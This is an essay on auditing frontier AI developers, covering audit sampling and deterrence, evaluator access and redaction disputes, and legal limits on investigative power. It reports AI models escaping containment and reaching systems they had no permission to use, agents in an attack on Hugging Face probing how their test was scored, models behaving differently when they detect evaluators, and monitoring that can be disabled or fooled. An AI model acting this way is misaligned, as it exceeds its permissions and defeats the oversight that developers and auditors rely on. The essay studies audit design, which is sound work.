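| Breaches flagged | Clean runs flagged | Found at random | Found from warnings alone | Found with the mix | Chance that the mix covers an unflagged breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5.1 | 8% |
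| 6 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 7.8 | 7% |
| 15 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 15.9 | 6% |
| 6 | 54 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| 6 | 114 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

Warnings that flag only one breach do worse on their own than random selection, but the auditor can still use them as part of a mix. False alarms can be a bigger problem. With 54 false alarms, the flagged runs use up all 60 audits, so no unflagged run is examined. With 114, the auditor can examine only half of the flagged runs, and the warnings are no better than chance. An auditor who expects many false alarms should therefore reserve some audits for random selection before looking at any warnings.

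Random audits also help the auditor judge the warnings. If the 43 random audits find 2 breaches, the auditor can estimate that about 27 of the 583 unflagged runs contain a breach, which would mean the monitoring software misses most breaches. Without the random audits, the auditor would know only that about a third of the warnings were right.

But the estimate is rough, and finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. If 27 of the 600 runs contained a breach, 60 random audits would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them.

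### When does a breach pay?

Audits can also prevent breaches, if companies expect to lose more from getting caught than they gain. A breach does not pay when:

**audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain**

The detection rate is the chance that an auditor who examines the right run recognises the breach. The example assumes a rate of 100%, which is optimistic, since inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw the acid deposits and did not understand them. If auditors recognised only half of the breaches they examined, the penalty would have to double.

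Suppose a breach saves the developer $1 million, perhaps because it avoids pausing an expensive training run. A $3 million fine, the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois and New York, is larger than that saving but may not deter the developer if it is unlikely to be caught.

| Audit plan | Chance that an audit covers the breach | Penalty needed to offset a $1 million gain | Largest gain that a $3 million fine offsets |
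|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | $10 million | $300,000 |
| Warnings alone, company knows the breach is unflagged | 0% | No penalty is enough | $0 |
| Mix, company knows the breach is unflagged | 7.4% | $13.6 million | About $220,000 |
| Warnings alone, company cannot predict the flags | 20% | $5 million | $600,000 |
| Mix, company cannot predict the flags | 26% | $3.9 million | About $780,000 |

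Audits triggered by software warnings deter a company more than random audits do if the company cannot tell which breaches the software will flag. But if its engineers learn what triggers a warning, they can avoid those triggers, and then only the random audits deter them. An audit body should therefore keep its warning criteria secret where it can, and also use random audits in case the company works out the criteria.

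Even under the best plan in the table, the $3 million fine is too small. Legislators could raise it, or base it on how long a breach lasts, as the FRONTIER Act would. They could also pay for more audits, but random audits alone would have to cover 200 of the 600 runs for a $3 million fine to offset a $1 million gain.

Very large fines have their own problems. In slides for the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2023), Pande and Ryan, two of the Gujarat researchers, criticised Indian environmental regulation as costly and bad at reducing pollution, and listed "large, infrequent penalties" among its features. A regulator may also hesitate to impose a huge fine, which would make companies take the threat less seriously.

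A cheaper option is to examine more runs whenever the auditor finds a breach. In the example, 60 random audits have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 breaches. If finding one led the auditor to examine all 600 runs, a developer that often broke the rules would almost certainly face penalties for every breach, but one with a single breach would still have a 90% chance of escaping notice.

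The formula assumes that somebody weighs the gain against the penalty. That fits a factory manager who switches off a filter to save money better than it fits an engineer whose model escapes unexpectedly. Still, the developer's managers choose how much to spend on containment and whether to stop after a first escape, and a likely penalty can affect those choices.

### Sampling within a company

The studies compared hundreds of factories, firms or villages. There are few enough leading frontier developers that an audit body could examine all of them each year, so the harder choice is what to examine inside each one.

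An auditor needs a complete list of a developer's runs before it can draw a fair sample. If the developer compiles the list, it can leave a run out, by mistake or on purpose. The auditor could check the list against records of computing use, because a large run uses a lot of processor time whatever the developer calls it.

Besides runs, an auditor might sample random hours of raw logs, to check whether monitoring software missed anything, and random decisions, such as alerts that staff closed without stopping a run. OpenAI's on-call staff made one such decision on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who sampled only incidents the company had classified as serious would probably have missed that decision.

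Severe breaches are too rare for an auditor to rely on small random samples to find them. If the developer whose unreleased model escaped twice had run 400 tests in that time, an auditor would need to examine about 310 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one escape.

AI developers are easier to audit than factories and road projects in one respect, because software can scan all of their logs. Auditors could use their own software to search every run for warning signs, such as an unexpected network connection, then check the flagged runs and a random sample of the others by hand. They should not rely entirely on the developer's monitoring system, because METR found that such systems could be disabled or fooled at some companies.

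It is also unclear whether the benefits in these studies extend to catastrophes. The studies found fewer workplace injuries and cleaner smoke, which are common problems that can be measured. An audit programme could make ordinary escapes less frequent without making the most serious one less likely, and no experiment of a practical size could measure a change in the risk of an event that has never happened.

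### Notice and surprise

Advance notice seems to explain only a small part of the false readings in Gujarat's factory audits. Under both the old and new rules, factories knew when auditors would visit and could run their filters or turn down their boilers that day. Yet auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than surprise checks found it under the old rules, and only about five points more often under the new ones.

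Advance notice could matter more for an AI developer, which might postpone a risky experiment until the auditors had left. The developer could not so easily change the record of last month's runs if somebody has kept a copy of the logs that staff cannot edit. The auditor can then announce the date of the visit but choose which runs to examine only after they have finished. The selection has to stay secret until the files are frozen, or staff may revise them, as KPMG's staff did.

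Companies should know how likely an audit is, though, because a risk they don't know about can't deter them. The Gujarat researchers told auditors that engineers would repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, but not which ones. Indonesian villages also knew they were certain to be audited, and misused less money as a result.

Logs may not show how staff would respond to an alarm in the middle of the night. Auditors could test this with an idea that Duflo and colleagues attribute to Rahman, who in 2012 proposed secretly changing something and checking whether the person on watch reports it. An auditor could plant a harmless imitation of an escape in a test environment and tell only a safety contact at the company when it will happen. After a few dozen such tests, the auditor would have a rough measure of how often the company's monitoring detects an escape and how often staff report one.

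## How much evidence should an auditor be able to reach?

An auditor needs access to a developer's logs and some help from its staff to sample its runs or plant an imitation escape. Outside the courts, the deepest examinations of frontier developers so far have depended on the developer's consent. These examinations show how much an outsider can learn with good access, and what they miss when the company sets the terms.

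### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best documented example. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began a planned two days of work in its offices that evening. After they asked how OpenAI had selected the data and pointed out that some was missing, it invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

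The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the attack, as Wijk and colleagues explain.

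Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

The investigators could not question the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset and wait for OpenAI to extract it.

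OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators state on the first page that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted cuts include some background on how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but the private version had more than 100.

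Critics think this falls well short of an independent investigation. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI agents he used for the analysis produced work that was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident". The investigators also disclosed that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

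The narrow scope was probably a bigger weakness than the short visit. On 27 June, within the agreed period, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and let the run continue. An auditor would want to know why, but none of the seven questions concerned the staff.

Still, the inquiry established facts that the public would otherwise have had to take on OpenAI's word. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on a model already on sale. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Wijk and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on a company to extract the data should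 run a check like this.

### Access that a company can refuse

Reviewers can still criticize a developer that consented to the review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

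But an evaluator that depends on invitations has to consider whether it will be invited back. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a "silent exit option" that let them withdraw without public notice. METR also says it challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Those choices are reasonable for an evaluator that needs a company's permission, but an auditor with a legal right to enter would have less reason to make them.

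Governments rely on consent too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot compel a developer to supply one. In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with the institute and its American counterpart although no rule required it, according to Hersey (2025). A year later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model only months earlier. It can lose access to a developer's models from one release to the next, however good its staff and methods are.

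### What each kind of access can reveal

People who write about audits often sort access by how much of the model the auditor can see. With "black-box" access, the auditor sends questions to the model and reads the answers. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to each answer, called activations.

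Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that an auditor who can see inside a model can attack it more effectively, interpret it better and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, documents, training data and internal test results.

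| Access | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model answers questions | Anything about models kept in-house |
| Activations | Signs that a model's answer is false or comes from a different input | What the model did last month |
| Weights | Abilities that safety training has suppressed | How the company uses the model |
| Logs | Past escapes, and alerts that staff closed | Events that nobody recorded |
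| Documents | What managers knew and promised | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Interviews | Why staff acted as they did, and where else to look | What staff do not know or are afraid to say |

Logs are more useful than weights for auditing a company's conduct. The developer whose unreleased model escaped twice could hand over the weights and still keep both escapes secret. Auditors might find by testing the model that it tends to escape, but they would need the logs or the engineers to learn that it had actually escaped.

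Logs of ordinary work also help with models that behave differently during tests. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that models gave more cautious answers when they appeared to be talking to employees of an AI laboratory, although the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

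Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. That is an exaggeration, since software can search a million documents, but someone still has to tell the auditor which odd entries matter.

Staff also have to feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an auditor's power to interview staff is of little use if staff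 think they could be fired for answering.

### Can more data make up for less access?

Companies resist opening up their models, so it would help to know when an auditor can do without that access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three tasks. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to stand in for a human auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it had and how large the probe was, and ran every combination 64 times.

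The first task was to measure unfairness. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, and the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With 4 to 100 queries per estimate, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. Letting the probe see inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

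In the second task, the probe had to detect cheating by the developer. The researchers built another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated cheating by sometimes replacing a classifier's answer with its answer to a different input. The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

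A probe given only the final yes or no scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. A classifier computes its answer in layers, and access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it still carried traces of the real input.

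The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). The researchers used existing transcripts in which the models had either answered honestly or followed instructions to answer falsely about facts they knew. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layer, it scored 0.90, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing access. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

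| Task | More queries or transcripts | A larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | Helps a lot | Helps if there is enough data | Helps little |
| Detect replaced answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, once the probe can see more than the answer | Rarely helps | Essential |
| Detect lies | Helps most when the probe cannot see inside | Helps little | One layer gives most of the benefit |

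The results behind these averages differed between the language models. For Mistral, more data could make up for missing layers. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. A law that set one level of access for every model could therefore require more access than necessary for some and too little for others.

The lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lies. Probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on others. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made this slightly worse. An auditor can't know in advance what kind of lie a model might tell, so even full internal access would not make such a detector reliable.

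The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Even so, negotiators should take seriously what the second task shows, which is that a company that won't open its model can reasonably offer more queries instead if the auditor is measuring the model's outputs, but not if the auditor doubts that the answers are genuine. An auditor could avoid that problem by running the model on its own computer, but would need the weights.

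An auditor also needs computing power to read a large body of evidence. During the August inquiry, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. An audit law should therefore provide auditors with computing power as well as evidence, preferably without making them use the audited company's own model.

### Four levels of assurance

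Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The auditor takes less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally impossible for now.

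The August inquiry doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because the investigators read material that few outsiders see but covered a single incident and relied on OpenAI to extract the data. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The labels would still be useful, because a finding of "no serious problems" means much less from an auditor who saw only what the company chose to show.

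The paper also proposes that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model. A serious incident or a new release would prompt a fresh review.

### Secrets, privacy and theft

Every increase in access creates some risk for the developer or its customers, and most of these risks have practical remedies.

Trade secrets are the companies' main concern. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators could carry their methods to rivals, according to Reuters. Measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would protect secrets, but engineers are unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator while a colleague listens. The bar on working at two laboratories is fairer, though it would be a burden in a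 field with so few qualified people.

Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive files, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise files too sensitive to share, but Greenblatt's complaint about his analysis agents is a reason for caution.

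Having auditors read documents in an on-site room makes the documents harder to remove, but if the company owns the computers, it may be able to see what the auditors search for. For this reason, the European Commission may require a provider to turn off logging of the Commission's evaluators.

User privacy matters most when an auditor reads logs of a released product. The auditor can ask for a sample with names removed, as the court did with ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case. It can also start with logs of internal tests, which should contain few messages from customers. In the hypothetical case, no customer has ever used the model.

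Legal privilege is harder to handle. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and Anthropic has reserved the right to keep such material out of published reports. A server log doesn't become privileged because a lawyer has read it. But if lawyers lead the investigation of an escape, the best analysis of what went wrong may be privileged. In American courts, a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the protection, so even a willing developer has a reason to refuse. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, and an AI audit law could do the same for developers and auditors.

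Theft of weights would be the most serious loss, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Auditors can usually avoid this risk by testing the model on the developer's machines and never holding a copy. If they need a copy, the law could limit access to people who have passed a background check and require that the weights stay on a computer with no outside connection.

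An auditor should be able to get an order to preserve a company's logs on much weaker grounds than it would need to read them, because preserving evidence involves much less risk. A preservation order makes the company keep its logs without revealing them to the auditor. The company must pay for storage, and customers' data may stay on its servers for longer, so the order should be limited to relevant records such as test logs.

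### Who decides what the public reads?

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic's outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "editorial independence". A Reuters report of 13 October on the negotiations shows that much was still unsettled. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to one that Reuters saw. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with now controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve new firms' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

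The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. How a company trains a model, for instance, may explain why the model misbehaves. Amodei has said Anthropic is not allowed to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Mowshowitz quotes a similar term from Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. But a company can follow that rule and still remove the evidence behind an unfavourable finding.

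For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

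Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second argument is a good one, but outsiders can't judge whether it covers everything Anthropic removed.

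METR had kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the August inquiry, by comparison, the investigators reported no important cuts beyond those they had noted. Every audit report should include a statement about its redactions.

A stronger safeguard would be to take the final decision about what to withhold away from the company. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes giving it to an independent reviewer with security expertise. The evaluator's conclusion would still be published, along with the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement. The company could correct errors but could not suppress a finding by disputing its wording.

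A government agency could do that job, but officials also withhold information. In June, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A law should therefore set a publication deadline that binds both the reviewer and the company. The audit body should always receive the full report.

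### Should suspicion open more?

One way to balance these costs is to make access depend on what the auditor already knows. An auditor could see basic records and samples in a routine examination, and more if there were a specific suspicion. Competition law follows a similar pattern, since authorities need better reasons to take more intrusive steps.

| Evidence | Routine examination | After a specific suspicion |
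|---|---|---|
| Records | Incident files, closed alerts and a full list of runs | Staff messages and other files on the suspected conduct |
| Logs | A software search of all runs; auditors read a sample | Complete logs of the runs in question and similar ones |
| Models | Queries and limited access to activations, including for in-house models | Weights, on the developer's machines |
| Staff | Short interviews with people who handle alerts | Longer interviews with the engineers and managers involved |
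| Preservation | Test logs, for a fixed period | Everything relevant, until the inquiry ends |

This rule would spare a careful company from having outsiders read its engineers' messages every year. It would also let an audit body concentrate its few experts where they are most likely to find problems.

The main objection is that shallow routine access may never produce the suspicion that the rule requires. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a probe given only final answers did no better than guessing, even with more queries. An auditor in that position would never have grounds to ask for more access, however badly the developer was cheating.

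The chance of discovering a problem can depend heavily on the routine examination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a serious problem and a routine examination has a 30% chance of finding a sign of it. If it does, deeper access has a 90% chance of confirming the problem. The overall chance of discovery is then 27%. Perfect confirmation would raise that to only 30%, but doubling the chance of finding a first sign would raise it to 54%.

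Legislators could reduce the problem by letting auditors examine a few randomly chosen projects in depth without any suspicion. If auditors chose one project in ten, the chance of discovery in the example would rise modestly, from 27% to about 33%. If the routine stage showed no sign at all, the chance would rise from zero to 9%. The audit body would also learn from the random examinations what its routine ones were missing.

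The standard for suspicion should also be low. A gap in the logs, a refusal to answer or two accounts that don't match should be enough for an auditor to look further into that subject. Requiring evidence of an actual breach would recreate the circular problem that private plaintiffs face in American courts.

A legal minimum could also become a maximum. According to Krywko, Amodei proposed in September that evaluators inside Anthropic get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. His offer does not depend on suspicion. A developer willing to go that far might cut back to the routine level once a law defined it. The law should state that companies may offer more.

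The rule would probably work for the developer whose model escaped twice if routine access matched the middle column of the table. The auditor would see that two runs had ended early, ask why, and learn that the model had reached systems it had no permission to use. That would justify reading the complete logs and interviewing the engineers who shut the runs down. But if routine access covered only released models and the incident reports that managers chose to write, the auditor would see neither run and would have no reason to ask for more.

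## What keeps audits without a complaint from being abused?

An official who needs no complaint to examine a company could examine it for a bad reason. Robert Jackson, who later wrote the *Morton Salt* opinion, warned federal prosecutors about this as attorney general in 1940. With so many laws to choose from, he said, a prosecutor can pick the man first and then look for an offence to pin on him. An AI audit body would face the same temptation, because almost any developer will at some point have closed an alert too early or fallen short of its own safety policy.

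Investigators can also widen an inquiry until they find something. In 1994 a panel of judges appointed Kenneth Starr to investigate Whitewater, an Arkansas land deal in which President Bill Clinton had invested. Four years later Starr sent Congress a report on whether Clinton had lied about an affair with a White House intern. The judges had added that subject at the attorney general's request, so a written scope did not prevent the change. But a wider inquiry can also uncover wrongdoing, and a judge later held Clinton in contempt for false testimony about the affair.

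Small firms suffer most from a broad demand, because they have few lawyers and can't easily take engineers off their work. A firm with 40 employees may give in to a weak accusation because fighting it would cost more.

Inspectors can also become too friendly with the companies they inspect. In May 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that offshore oil inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and other gifts from the industry. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

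### Media Matters

Recent American cases mostly concern the first danger, political targeting. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network X had appeared beside antisemitic posts, and that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Within days Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened a consumer protection investigation into Media Matters. He demanded its communications with X employees, records of its spending and reporting process, and the sources of funding for its work on X.

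Paxton had not asked a court to enforce the demand, but Media Matters could sue at once because the demand had already led its reporters to censor themselves and made other groups less willing to work with the organization. A federal judge blocked the demand in 2024 because it was probably retaliation for speech, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2025.

The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand on 20 May 2025. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), it covered twenty categories of records, including budgets, methods for evaluating news sources, and everything Media Matters held on thirteen other organisations that rate websites. A judge will not normally hear a recipient's objections to an FTC demand until the agency sues. The commissioners refused Media Matters' request to withdraw or narrow the demand. Media Matters also sued,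 and the judge agreed to hear the case because the demand was already harming its speech. In August 2025 the judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for Media Matters' reporting.

The D.C. Circuit left that order in place by a two-to-one vote in October. The majority relied partly on Andrew Ferguson's statements while he was seeking to become FTC chairman, including a promise to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left". He had also hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The FTC had left out the explanation of the suspected violation that its statute requires, attaching only a generic ten-year resolution that predated the article. It added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

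Judge Justin Walker dissented. He wrote that the FTC had sent seventeen demands in an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain media, and that no decision-maker at the FTC had said anything about Media Matters before the inquiry began. The majority answered that the FTC had not shown that the other demands were as broad as the one to Media Matters.

No court gave a final ruling on the FTC's motive. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the agency withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in May the agency promised never to send Media Matters a similar demand. Media Matters' president claims in National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC was avoiding a defeat.

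In a similar case, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, accuses the FTC of retaliation. The FTC replied that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm from a subpoena that the agency later withdrew (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). If courts accept that argument, an agency could frighten a company with a demand and withdraw it before anyone ruled on it.

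### First Choice

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. In 2022 a "strike force" set up by the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, accused groups like it of misleading women and invited the public to complain. Nobody complained about First Choice, but Platkin subpoenaed it in 2023.

Platkin demanded 28 categories of documents, according to the Supreme Court's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). They included the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one web page. He later explained that he wanted to ask a sample of donors whether First Choice had misled them about its work.

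First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline. Two lower courts threw out the case because no court had yet ordered the group to comply. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them because donors may stay away as soon as a hostile official asks for their names, so the injury begins with the demand. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, and in June First Choice again asked the trial court to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

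Paxton is a Republican and Platkin a Democrat, so legislators in both parties have reason to worry about how the other would use audit powers. But these rulings would not help most developers much. Media Matters and First Choice both showed harm to speech or association, and King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) notes that their effect outside such cases is unsettled. A demand for logs of escaped agents would probably not cause such harm. A developer would have a better case if an official asked for its staff's messages about AI regulation.

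### When does a policy become a grudge?

An improper motive is hard to prove because elected governments are entitled to have priorities. In 2025 the US Justice Department subpoenaed more than twenty providers of gender-affirming care for young people, in what it called a fraud investigation. Several judges threw out subpoenas as attempts to intimidate the providers. But on 14 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that President Trump's goal of ending such care was not an improper purpose (*Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The court sent the provider's other objections back to the trial judge.

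By that reasoning, a president who wanted to slow AI development could probably order more audits of every developer. Singling out one developer because its chief executive had criticised the president would be closer to the Media Matters case.

Officials who lose one power may also switch to another. After judges blocked its first subpoenas to providers, the Justice Department obtained new ones from a grand jury in Texas, according to Law Dork's *Federal judge blocks DOJ from seeking NYC trans care information*. In June 2026, a New York judge stopped the department from getting one hospital's patient records. The patients had learned of the request only because the hospital believed state law required it to tell them.

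### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The best-documented claim that a government has punished an AI developer concerns government purchasing. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful use". In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered its products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

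The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found unlawful retaliation and set aside one designation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a danger. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her finding that officials had "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

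On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier's reasons for restricting its product don't matter under that statute. It accepted that Claude's built-in limits and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

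The FTC opened its investigation of AI companies in the same summer. The investigation also covers OpenAI and others, so the timing is weak evidence of a grudge against Anthropic. But a developer in a dispute with one part of the government has reason to worry about what information another part will share.

### The safeguards and their costs

**Written reasons** mainly protect against political targeting, because an official who must name the suspected breach at the start can't invent one later. The reasons have to be specific. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that described the conduct under investigation only as unlawful practices in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges. But detailed reasons may reveal which engineer provided information, so an audit body might give a judge the full version and the company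 a shorter one. In a routine examination, the reason can simply be that it is the company's turn.

**A stated scope** limits how far an audit can widen. It also delays auditors who find a different problem and need permission to pursue it. Someone outside the audit team should decide whether to grant it, since the team will usually think its new lead is worth following.

Neutral selection rules, like those in OSHA's inspection plans, leave officials less room to target their enemies, but they also send inspectors to some companies that are doing well. Officials can't use these rules to decide which tips to follow. For audits based on suspicion, a law could require approval from two officials appointed by different people. All the FTC's commissioners were Republicans when it sent its demand to Media Matters.

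**Court review** before the company hands anything over can stop a biased or overbroad demand, but it is slow. The FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters almost eleven months after making it. First Choice had been in court for more than two years when it won the right to have its case heard. A developer could train and retire several models in that time. The law could give the judge a few weeks to rule, while a preservation order stops the developer from deleting its logs.

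**Limits on reusing evidence** keep an audit from becoming a search on behalf of the whole government. For example, an AI law could bar auditors from passing what they learn to procurement officials. The drawback is that somebody may have to ignore real wrongdoing. European competition officials may not use documents from one inquiry as evidence in an unrelated one, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that they may open a new inquiry because of what they saw. An AI law could copy that rule, with an exception for imminent danger.

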